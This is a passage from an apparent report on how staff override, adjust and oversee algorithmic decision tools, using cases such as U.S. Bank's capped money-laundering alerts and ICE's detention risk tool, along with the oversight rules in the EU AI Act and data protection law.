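If the organisation knows how often the model is wrong, however, the override rate limits how many mistakes staff could have corrected. Suppose 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, so even if every change fixed a mistake, they would have corrected only about one mistake in 17. Leaving most mistakes uncorrected would not prove automation bias, because counsellors may have lacked the information to recognise them.

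The direct test of automation bias is to measure how often staff agree with the tool in cases where it is known to be wrong. A comparison group should decide the same cases without seeing the tool's output, to show how many people would make the same mistake unaided. The main weakness of the 2025 trial with doctors was that it had no group working without ChatGPT.

Imagine 40 cases in which a benefits tool wrongly recommends refusal:

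| | Staff who see the wrong recommendation | Staff who see no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 60% refuse | 20% refuse |
| Office B | 60% refuse | 60% refuse |

Staff in both offices agree with the tool equally often. In Office A, the recommendation raises wrongful refusals by 40 percentage points, which is strong evidence of automation bias. In Office B, it makes no difference, so the cases are probably difficult or the files lack an important fact. Training staff to doubt the tool might help Office A, but Office B needs better information.

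The test should also include cases where the tool is right. Otherwise, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To detect omission errors, the test needs cases where the tool fails to flag something it should, as in Skitka's experiment.

An organisation can test staff with wrong recommendations from closed cases whose correct answers later became clear, as long as staff don't remember the cases. A software fault can also supply wrong recommendations, as it did in Allegheny County, where child welfare workers caught many scores that were too low. Document checking is easier to test because the right answer is known from the start. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions tables, accepting or flagging each one. In bail and similar decisions, missing outcomes make it much harder to tell which recommendations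 were wrong.

Managers could also plant wrong recommendations among live cases, provided someone intercepts each decision before it affects anyone. The planted errors should be rare, because staff who often see mistakes will probably become more watchful than usual. If a team of 20 handles 50 cases each per week, planting one in every 100 would produce 40 test cases in four weeks. That is enough to reveal a serious problem across the team, but each person would see only about two, far too few to judge them individually.

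## How adjusted settings drift from what was intended

Staff can change a tool's behaviour without rejecting its advice. For example, they may raise a threshold in a busy month, edit a rule colleagues keep complaining about, or fill in a form to get the expected score. Drift occurs when changes like these gradually move a tool's behaviour away from its approved purpose. It is hard to notice because each change usually solves a real problem for the person who makes it, and nobody has to decide to change the tool's purpose.

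### Alerts capped to fit the staff

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In April 2004, U.S. Bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace. One part of it, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank later added rules, called queries, to detect particular warning signs.

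On the vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts per month rather than alert on everything above a chosen score. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2018), which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, this number was cut from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. The bank also capped the six queries that usually produced the most alerts.

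When a bank caps the number of transactions its investigators review, the threshold depends on the workload. Suppose the cap is 500 a month, and in a normal month 500 transactions score above 80. If 1,000 score above 80 the next month, investigators still review only 500, so the threshold rises to perhaps 85 without anyone changing it. The bank would then miss the largest number of suspicious transactions in the months when they were most common.

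An alert is no use if nobody has time to read it, and the people who set the caps wanted investigators to concentrate on the queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. The Danish Business Authority's lab also considers how much time case workers have when it discusses thresholds with them. But U.S. Bank capped the queries too. American rules require a bank to set its thresholds according to risk and employ enough people to handle the alerts, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2018) found that the bank had devoted too few resources to this work. In 2012 the bank had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

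The bank also had good evidence that its limits were too tight. From at least 2007, investigators checked samples of alerts that fell just below the cut-off. In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told his superior that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to a report to the authorities (he gave this as 26%, but it is 36%). Over the year to November 2011, the share that led to a report averaged between 30% and 80% for four queries.

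These figures were bad by the rule for choosing a threshold. If 36% of the alerts deserve a report, ignoring them makes sense only if a needless investigation does more than half as much harm as a missed report. If 80% do, a needless investigation would have to do more than four times as much harm as a missed report.

Members of the committee that tuned the system wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the checks instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the threshold anyway. The employee who suggested this reason admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because he knew the bank's regulator could ask to see them.

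Later that year, a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the cap on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly number of alerts stayed between 380 and 610, even though the new setting appeared to reflect a judgement about risk.

An alert count that stays level while the business grows is therefore a warning sign, although risk could have stayed level too. A high share of real cases just below the threshold is much stronger evidence.

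After the regulator discovered the caps in 2014, the bank reanalysed six months of transactions without the caps and with wider monitoring. This produced 24,179 extra alerts and 2,121 extra reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. Only about 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier samples, presumably because many came from well below the old cut-offs. The analysis also covered gaps in monitoring money transfers, so the caps did not cause every missed report. A report records only a suspicion, so these figures do not measure how much money laundering the bank missed.

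The penalties came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018), a law firm's summary of the case. They also covered other failures, including the bank's delay in reporting a customer who ran an illegal lending business.

This drift came from managers who kept staffing low and a committee that set the caps, not from front-line investigators. Several employees warned that the limits were a problem. The case is a reason to watch whoever controls a threshold, but it is weak evidence of what investigators would have done with that control.

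### Rules rewritten to match existing decisions

A tool can also drift when staff keep overruling it and its owners change it to match the staff's decisions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made such changes to its Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain people facing deportation. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's rules from documents they obtained through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit.

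ICE introduced the tool nationwide between November 2012 and January 2013. Officials said it would make detention more consistent and tie it to risk. The tool adds up points for danger to the public and for risk of flight, converts each total to low, medium or high, and looks up the combination in a table. It does not learn from data. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of release on bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. Whatever the tool recommended, a supervisor made the final decision and had to explain any override.

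By February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations, most often because the person was in expedited removal, a fast procedure for deporting people without a hearing. The tool recommended bond for these people, and supervisors refused it. Within months, ICE changed the tool to recommend detention without bond for them. This looks like a correction, because Evans and Koulish list expedited removal among the cases in which detention is mandatory, and the original rules did not reflect that.

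The next most common cause was drunk driving. In about 30% of cases involving a drunk driving charge or conviction, supervisors refused bond when the tool had recommended it. Some field offices never offered bond to these people.

In January 2014, ICE changed the scoring. Headquarters told field offices that the new version would better match the agency's priorities and the decisions supervisors were already making. Headquarters expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override". The next table shows the effect on someone whose only offence was possessing a drug other than marijuana, with a conviction within the past five years.

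| | Before January 2014 | From January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the conviction | 2 | 4 |
| Highest total that counts as low danger | 4 | 3 |
| Danger to the public | Low | Medium |
| Recommendation if flight risk is low | Release | Supervisor decides |

Suppose supervisors had been detaining 60 of every 100 people like this. Before the change, ICE would have recorded 60 overrides, each with an explanation. Afterwards, supervisors could detain the same 60 people without recording any overrides. When overrides fall after a rule change but decisions stay the same, the organisation has changed the tool to match what its staff were already doing.

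Supervisors were more lenient than the tool in some respects, and some of the changes made the tool more lenient. In February 2013 the tool recommended release for 0.8% of people, but supervisors released 10%, partly because the tool left 20% of cases for them to decide. The 2014 version gave more credit for close family and a stable address. It also recommended release for people with low danger and medium flight risk, whose cases the tool had previously left to supervisors.

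Evans and Koulish asked ICE for the evidence behind the scores and the changes to them, but received none. They conclude that ICE relabelled the same conduct as more dangerous because supervisors were already detaining people for it, not because people released as low-risk had committed new crimes. ICE may have had an analysis it did not release, but it told its own field offices that it had made the changes to match priorities and existing decisions.

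### Overrides, politics and the end of the release recommendation

ICE changed the tool again in February 2015 to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country illegally after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points for flight risk, and nine were enough for a "high" rating. A history of avoiding deportation no longer counted, although it seems like better evidence that someone might flee. The tool also stopped recommending bond. But ICE reduced the points for most traffic offences to zero, which made that part of the score reflect actual danger more closely.

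In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release. The tool could still recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* used this sudden change to estimate the recommendation's effect, and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The recommendation had therefore influenced officers, but they still released some people without it.

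ICE's message to its field offices links the 2014 changes to overrides. The 2015 documents cite the president's priorities instead. For 2017, ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, as saying it wanted to align the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

Some researchers think officers' preferences also mattered. *The Human Factor* argues that context, including the political preferences of ICE agents, affected both how officers used the tool and how the agency edited it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* claims that officers "manipulated the risk tool" by detaining low-risk people across the board, a practice that came to define the no-release policy around New York City. These explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from patterns of decisions, which could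 look similar whether officers wanted to detain more people or leaders told them to.

The 2015 and 2017 changes also differ from typical drift. An elected government can give an agency new priorities, and an early ICE guide had already described the tool as supporting enforcement priorities, so it was never meant only to measure risk. The problem is that ICE kept the term "flight risk" for a score that now depended mainly on when someone had entered the country or received a deportation order. A supervisor who saw a "high" rating could easily have thought it predicted that the person would flee, when it mostly reflected enforcement policy.

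Critics say the result was automatic detention. The Intercept (2020) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the tool had become a rubber stamp for decisions that the law required officers to make individually. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs' lawyers say ICE kept using the 2017 version after a court had prohibited the stricter practices ICE adopted that year. If they are right, deciding that a setting was wrong is not always enough to get it reversed.

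### Experts who edit a model directly

Changing a model to match what staff believe can also improve it, because experts sometimes know that a pattern in the data is misleading. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than those without it. The records may show this only because doctors treated the patients with asthma more intensively. A doctor would be right to correct the model before anyone used it to decide who could safely go home.

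Such a correction is fairly easy in a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, like the one in the bicycle experiment. The doctor can raise asthma's contribution without changing the others. Programs such as GAM Changer let experts redraw these contributions on a chart without writing code.

This edit works much as it did when ICE gave more points to drug possession. But the doctor can explain the misleading pattern and check that explanation against treatment records, while ICE pointed to what its supervisors were already doing. It helps to test the edited model on cases that nobody used when making the edit. If its predictions match staff judgments more often but are no better at predicting outcomes, the edit has probably only copied staff opinions. In the asthma example, though, the test would need to account for treatment. Otherwise the original model would appear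 more accurate, because it had correctly learned that patients who received intensive care were more likely to survive.

### Inputs chosen for the output they produce

Staff who cannot edit a model may still control what goes into it. If a case worker thinks a family needs help but expects a low score, she may record an uncertain answer as a "yes". This can feel like ordinary judgement, since the form has no box for "probably", and it saves her from justifying an override. The Polish counsellors who assigned profiles to unemployed people could have done the same.

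The ICE tool left several such choices to officers, including whether someone was affiliated with a gang. The permitted grounds included certain tattoos and identification by an untested informant. From February 2015, an affiliation added nine points, enough for a "high" danger rating and a recommendation to detain without bond. In one training example, ICE told officers to record an affiliation for a man who had been close to a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself.

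An officer who wanted to detain someone could therefore use this field to get a detention recommendation without recording an override. The documents show that this was possible, but not that officers did it deliberately.

Successful manipulation is hard to detect because the tool's output then matches what the person who manipulated it wanted. A changed answer is weak evidence of manipulation, since it may be a proper correction. An unusual number of scores just past a cut-off is stronger evidence, especially when staff can see the score before they finish the form. An organisation can also compare how often colleagues with similar cases choose a particular answer to a question that requires judgement.

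Sometimes the problem is that staff never enter the relevant information. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied a Danish job centre where case workers had to classify people on benefits as either ready to work or ready for measures that might make them employable. Among themselves, the case workers divided the second group into "light" cases, who might manage a part-time job, and "heavy" ones, for whom this was unrealistic. The distinction helped them handle cases, but they kept it out of the records because it involved judgements about people's character that they considered unsuitable to record formally.

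Their silence may protect people from a label that would be hard to lose, but it also leaves a useful distinction out of the records used to train any model. Suppose half of the light cases and a tenth of the heavy ones could find part-time work. If the groups are the same size and nothing else in the records separates them, a model would give everyone a 30% chance, which is too low for the light cases and too high for the heavy ones. Petersen and colleagues did not test such a model, so they do not show how large the error would be in practice.

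The U.S. Bank employee also left the real reason for a decision out of the record, in his case to avoid trouble with a regulator. Someone checking for drift who read only the written reasons could miss both omissions. Watching how staff discuss and handle cases would reveal more, though they may not speak openly if they expect managers to use what they say against them.

### Different settings for similar cases

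Similar people can get different decisions depending on which office handles their case, even when every office has a sensible reason for its own settings. ICE officials reported that some field offices automatically detained people picked up for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. All the offices used the same tool, but ICE had told staff that the tool did not replace local guidance on bond.

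Different settings do not always have this effect. The hospitals that used the sepsis model needed different thresholds to catch the same share of cases, whereas the ICE offices applied different policies to the same offence.

An organisation can tell these situations apart by giving every office the same set of closed cases and comparing the decisions. If the decisions differ, it should ask whether local conditions explain the gap. A hospital whose patients get higher scores has a good reason for a higher threshold. An office short of staff has a practical reason to send fewer flags, but the people it overlooks are no less likely to need action.

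### Training a model on staff decisions

Adjustments can outlast the people who made them if developers use the resulting decisions to train the next version of the model. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining as a common way to keep models current, but warns against doing it carelessly when a model strongly influences its own future data. In its example of predictive policing, if police send more officers to a neighbourhood because of a model's predictions, those officers may make more arrests there even if crime is no higher. The neighbourhood then looks more dangerous in the data used to retrain the model.

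The same thing could happen with a fraud model. In the next table, bakeries and flower shops are equally likely to be fraudulent, but the model has learned to rate bakeries as riskier. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that reviewers choose at random within each trade and spot every fraud they review.

| | Bakeries | Flower shops |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual frauds | 20 | 20 |
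| Companies reviewed | 500 | 50 |
| Frauds found | 10 | 1 |
| Apparent fraud rate if unreviewed companies count as honest | 1% | 0.1% |

If developers train the next model on these records, bakeries will seem ten times as risky as flower shops. Reviewers will then check even more bakeries, and the gap may grow.

Developers could leave out the unreviewed companies instead of assuming that they are honest. They would then correctly estimate the fraud rate at 2% for both trades. But this works only because reviewers chose companies at random within each trade. In practice, a model selects the companies that score highest, so the reviewed companies differ from the rest and their fraud rate may not be representative.

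In medicine, good treatment can make a useful alert look wrong. A sepsis alert may prompt a nurse to call a doctor, who gives antibiotics early enough to stop the patient from meeting the criteria for sepsis. The record then shows a high score but no sepsis. A model trained on such records may learn to give similar patients lower scores and stop alerting staff to them. A false alarm can also look correct if developers count an order for antibiotics as evidence of sepsis, because the alarm itself may have prompted an unnecessary order.

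Training on overrides, by contrast, teaches the model to predict what staff will decide rather than what will happen to the person. This automates what ICE did by hand in 2014. Agreement between staff and the model will probably rise whether or not decisions improve. Few case workers at the Swedish employment service did better than the algorithm, so copying every override would have been a poor way to improve it.

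Some overrides still contain useful information, such as a jobseeker's news that she is about to start work. Developers could add that fact as an input and let the model learn its importance from employment records. They could then exclude overrides that reflected only a case worker's general impression.

The clearest sign of a feedback loop is that a model appears to improve on the cases staff chose to examine but does no better on a random sample. Another warning sign is that flags become concentrated on one group from one version to the next, although that group's actual risk may have risen.

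### Telling a correction from drift

A model can drift from its purpose even if staff are banned from adjusting it, because the world changes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that a model trained on old employment data can become less accurate as the labour market changes, and that people who want to avoid detection may adapt to a fraud model. They add that public institutions often have too few technical staff to monitor for such changes. If the Danish Business Authority had not responded when fraudsters moved on from bakeries, its model would have kept flagging the wrong companies.

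An adjustment should be judged by whether it improved decisions for the approved purpose. An organisation can determine this only from outcomes in a sample that includes cases the tool did not flag. Staff opinions cannot show whether the people they want to flag are a higher risk.

Suppose a team raises its fraud threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 and then reviews 400 of the companies that fall between the two. As in the earlier fraud example, a missed fraud does as much harm as 50 needless reviews. If 24 of the 400 are fraudulent, the higher threshold avoids 376 needless reviews but causes harm equal to 1,200, so the team should move it back. If only one is fraudulent, the change avoids 399 needless reviews and causes harm equal to only 50, so it is a correction. In either case, the team might have justified the change by saying that too many flags were false.

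U.S. Bank had already run a version of this test. Its samples came only from just below the cut-off, but they were enough to show that the caps were too tight and the bank should lower its thresholds. The relevant evidence for the 2014 change to the immigration tool would have been whether released people with a recent drug conviction were more likely to commit crimes than others rated low-risk. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had used such evidence.

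The test does not suit every change. ICE did not need outcome data to make the tool follow the law on expedited removal. An organisation may also lower its threshold because it has decided that missed cases matter more than it once thought. Someone with the authority to make that decision should make it openly, because no sample can show how much harm a missed case does.

Some outcomes are also unavailable, as they were for the defendants whom bail judges detained. If an agency detains everyone in a group, it never gets the evidence that could show the policy was a mistake.

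## Limits, records and law for staff adjustments

Outcome data can show that staff moved a threshold the wrong way, but only after the new setting has affected people. Organisations can also restrict changes in advance and keep the records they would need to reverse them. Researchers have tested few of these measures in workplaces, so the evidence for them comes mainly from known failures and from experiments on related problems.

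### Six ways to bound an adjustment

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Cost to staff | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range for the threshold | Extreme settings that hide many real cases | Asking permission for larger changes | Experiments with limits on forecasts, not thresholds |
| Named roles that may change it | Changes that alter colleagues' work without their agreement | Waiting for someone else to act | Users' stated preferences |
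| Preview on past cases | Judging a setting only by its false alarms | A few minutes per change | Experiments with similar displays |
| Recorded reason | Changes that nobody can later explain or reverse | Writing and filing the reason | In use in Denmark, with no measured effect |
| Expiry date for mutes | Faults that people forget once the alerts stop | A decision on each expiry date | Only recommended |
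| Random review of unflagged cases | Misses that nobody sees | Many reviews that find nothing | U.S. Bank's checks just below its cut-off |

A permitted range should limit the harm a change can do, which depends on more than how far the threshold moves. In the earlier fraud example, the total cost barely changes between thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2, yet the model flags about 2,250 companies at 0.8 and only about 1,290 at 1.2. Reviewers could therefore cut their workload by more than 40% within this range, missing about 20 more frauds but saving almost enough time to make up for them. The same move could do far more damage with a model whose scores lie closer together.

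The limits should also stay fixed around the approved setting. If staff may move a threshold by 0.05 a month from its current value, they can raise it from 0.7 to 0.9 in four months without breaking the rule. A narrow range does not necessarily make the tool less acceptable. In the student forecasting experiments, being allowed to make very small adjustments was enough to attract people, although those adjustments did not involve setting a threshold.

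Some users would rather leave the settings to someone else. In *Beyond the Interface*, Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) analysed focus groups and interviews about AI systems such as video surveillance, with participants from universities, law enforcement, detention facilities and shops. Participants wanted to know how the system produced its alerts, but they did not want everyone to have access to its settings. They expected designated people to control the core settings and ordinary users to review the alerts. The paper does not report how many participants held this view. The preference also does not show that designated people choose better settings, and at U.S. Bank a committee set the harmful caps.

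It can be hard to tell which controls need a designated person, because a simple yes-or-no button can matter more than a slider on an administrator's page. In the surveillance system that Mafi and colleagues built, users watch a short clip and answer whether the alert was correct. One answer removes the clip from everyone else's queue, and the system later uses the answers for retraining. A hurried "no" could hide a real incident from colleagues and train the model to ignore similar ones. An organisation should therefore assign roles according to what each control affects.

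A preview applies a proposed threshold to past cases and shows what would have changed. A preview of the fraud reviewers' move from 1.5 to 2.5 would have shown that it avoided about 590 needless reviews but missed 76 of the 138 frauds they had been catching. Students in a study by Botzer and colleagues chose better thresholds when they could see the likely results of each setting, which suggests that previews would help.

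However, previews are much more reliable for raising a threshold than for lowering it. Staff have already reviewed the companies that would lose their flags under a higher threshold and know which were fraudulent, but nobody has examined the companies that a lower threshold would newly flag. The software can count the extra flags but not the extra frauds, so a preview could make a lower threshold seem to bring only extra work. Reviewing a sample of those companies first would correct this.

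A recorded reason is more useful if it includes a prediction. Staff might write, "We expect no more than one fraud among every 100 companies that lose their flag," which a colleague can check three months later. But forms discourage good changes as well as bad ones, so a single line may be enough for a change within the permitted range, with a fuller explanation for anything beyond it. Even a full explanation can be false, as the minutes at U.S. Bank were.

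Expiry dates suit temporary threshold changes as well as mutes. A team that raises its threshold for a busy month may leave it there, and colleagues who join later will assume it is the normal setting. Unlike a muted model, a threshold can safely return to its approved value automatically on the expiry date.

### How many unflagged cases to review

The number of random reviews needed depends on how rare the misses are. If a share p of unflagged cases needed action, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the organisation needs

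n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 1% of unflagged cases needed action, this gives 299 reviews. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise only 70% of the cases that needed action.

| Share of unflagged cases that needed action | Reviews needed if reviewers recognise every one | Reviews needed if they recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
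| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

A check that finds no fraud can still miss many cases. If reviewers check 300 of the companies that the fraud model leaves unflagged at a threshold of 1.5 and find no fraud, the true rate among unflagged companies could still be nearly 1%, or about 90 missed frauds.

Even more reviews are needed to notice that misses have become more common. When the fraud reviewers raise their threshold from 1.5 to 2.5, the share of unflagged companies that are fraudulent rises from about 0.7% to 1.4%. A sample of 1,000 unflagged companies would contain about seven frauds on average at the old setting and 14 at the new one. If the agency investigated whenever a sample contained 12 or more frauds, it would catch the change about three times in four and investigate needlessly about once in 25 samples.

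Those 1,000 reviews would be more work than reviewing all of the roughly 790 flags the model produces at 1.5. The agency could spread them over a longer period, but it would then learn of the problem later. For this particular change, a preview would have revealed the problem with almost no effort. Random review is worth the effort mainly for problems that don't show up in past reviews, such as a new kind of fraud or a fault in the model.

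Reviewers may also look less carefully if they know the model did not flag a case. Mixing sampled and flagged cases without marking which is which would reduce this problem, as long as reviewers do not need information contained in the flag.

### Regular evaluation at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority, whose case workers can move thresholds and mute models, has made several of these measures part of a procedure called X-RAI. Nagbøl and Müller (2020), in *X-RAI*, describe four forms that the agency's staff complete at different stages of a model's life:

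| Form | Stage | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model Impact and Clarification | Before launch | Purpose, data, explainability and the consequences of errors |
| Evaluation Plan | Before launch | Who will evaluate the model, when and with what data, and when to retrain or mute it |
| Evaluation Support | In use | Results of the evaluation, the threshold and whether to keep the model |
| Retraining Execution | In use | Why the model needs retraining, and what data are available for it |

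A case worker who would normally do the model's task checks the live model's classifications to evaluate it. The specialist responsible for the model fills in part of a form before a meeting, where case workers, data scientists and others complete it and decide together whether to keep the model running, retrain it or shut it down.

Under X-RAI, each model's plan gives a date for the first of these meetings and an expected frequency, taking account of busy periods. Nagbøl and Müller encourage an early first meeting because it is hard to predict how complex models such as neural networks will handle new data.

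Models also differ in when they need retraining. Before launch, the participants write down what percentages count as good or bad performance and when they should retrain or mute the model. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result later. When a model needs retraining, staff record the suspected cause, any sign of bias, whether other models depend on its output and whether everyone involved agrees. The retrained model then goes through the process again from the first form.

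The evaluation form has four fields for thresholds: the current setting, its history, whether to change it and why. These would let the agency notice a series of small increases that each seemed reasonable at the time. The form also has a field for the number of cases in the evaluation, with a note to find the minimum. In the sampling example, the agency could easily detect from 50 documents that a model misreads one in ten, but would learn very little about rare fraud.

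A case worker's opinion is a good standard for evaluating the Signature model but a much weaker one for Company Registration, because fraud is harder to recognise. The Company Registration evaluation may therefore measure how often the model agrees with staff rather than how often it is correct, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this.

The agency later developed the first form into a separate risk assessment tool. Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher built and revised it between April 2019 and March 2021, as they describe in *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Early versions took too long to complete, and data scientists struggled with questions about the purpose of the system. The final version therefore has one module for the unit that will use the system, one for the data scientists who build it, and one that both groups complete together with a facilitator. The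 system cannot go into use until they can answer "yes" to every question in the shared module, such as whether the system is free from discriminating biases.

Future users also describe the consequences of each of the four possible results: a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Combining these descriptions with the model's error counts shows whether the system is likely to do more good than harm. The descriptions could also help the agency choose a guidance threshold, because people have to discuss how bad a miss is before anyone is tired of false alarms.

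By 2020 the agency had tried parts of X-RAI on nine models and made the procedure mandatory for every model its lab developed. But it had used the evaluation form only five times, on three models, and the retraining form only twice. Nagbøl and Müller consider the procedure a success because the agency adopted it, but adoption doesn't show that it reduced errors. A later edition, *X-RAI* (2024), followed six years of collaboration between the agency and the IT University of Copenhagen.

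*The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) presents the agency's checks on models after launch as an example for other organisations and offers four recommendations. The recommendations are based on the experience of one agency, which adopted AI early and had its own data scientists. According to the IT University of Copenhagen, the agency also gave 956,657 Danish kroner to the project behind the article. An office that buys a finished product might be able to copy the agency's meetings but would probably depend on the vendor for retraining.

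### Overriding and stopping a system under the EU AI Act

The Danish agency chose its own procedure, but European law will require some organisations to let people intervene. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most governments had responded to AI with non-binding recommendations such as ethics guidelines. The European Union instead chose binding rules in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

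The rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help authorities decide who qualifies for public benefits, and tools that police use to estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A model used to detect fraudulent company registrations is not obviously on the list.

These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

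Article 14 of the Act is mainly addressed to the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
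- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Among these powers, disregarding or reversing an output is an override, and stopping the system is similar to muting it. The list doesn't include moving a threshold. Article 14 gives these powers only to the people whom the organisation assigns to oversight.

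The requirement to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, because learning about it prevented only some of the students' errors in Skitka's experiment. Providers could meet the requirement more convincingly by testing whether people catch the system's errors.

Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to believe that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Six months of logs would not have revealed the drift at U.S. Bank, where the caps tightened over several years.

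The proposal that led to the Omnibus would have relaxed a separate duty to improve employees' general knowledge of AI. According to a Council of the EU summary, the European Commission and national governments would promote this knowledge instead, while deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training duties.

### When a new threshold becomes a new system

The Act limits how far a deployer can move a threshold, although Article 14 does not mention thresholds. If the instructions give a permitted range, the deployer must stay within it. A deployer that goes much further may become legally responsible as the provider. Slides from Denmark's digital agency, which PwC (2024) published, list the three ways a deployer can become the provider: putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially or changing its intended purpose.

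The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a provider tests a benefits tool at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8 and describes this range in its assessment. An office that raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 has made a planned change. If it raises the threshold to 0.95 and the tool then misses most of the people it should find, the office has a weaker argument that it is still using the system the provider assessed. The Act doesn't specify where between these settings a change becomes substantial.

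This gives providers a reason to test and publish a range instead of a single number. They might also choose a very narrow range to limit their responsibility, leaving an office with unusual cases unable to choose a suitable threshold. The risk of becoming the provider matters little to an agency that builds its own models, as the Danish Business Authority does, because it is already the provider.

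Denmark has added little to these rules so far. Its supplementary law covers only enforcement of the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*. Danish Standards, the national standards body, has published a specification for decision support in public case work, but it contains recommendations rather than requirements.

### Meaningful human involvement under data protection law

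Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

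An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output without reading it. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires oversight by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to lend. If case workers follow a model nearly every time, a court might therefore treat the model's output as the decision, even though the workers have the right to overrule it.

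The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make many significant decisions this way, with stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. They must inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

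The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that for human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it. They also need the authority and competence to depart from it, and should take other relevant factors into account. The regulator wrote this guidance under the old law, but it remains a sensible reading of the new phrase. Robodebt, where staff were told to accept the system's calculations, would be hard to reconcile with the guidance.

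Changing a threshold can change who receives a solely automated decision, although neither the EU nor the UK rule is about such changes. Suppose a benefits office automatically refuses claims that score above 0.9, and case workers decide the rest. If a case worker lowers the cut-off to 0.8, people who score between 0.8 and 0.9 will no longer have a person consider their claim before it is decided. She has not examined any of these people's circumstances, so her choice of cut-off is unlikely to count as human involvement in each refusal.

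If the office instead uses the model only to select claims for review and pays the others automatically, raising the threshold lets more claims through without review, and the people who are paid have little reason to complain. Taxpayers pay for any missed errors, but Article 22 protects people affected by automated decisions and doesn't regulate how thoroughly an agency looks for fraud. The organisation's own records are therefore the main way to find out why staff raised the threshold.

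### Oversight as cover for a flawed tool

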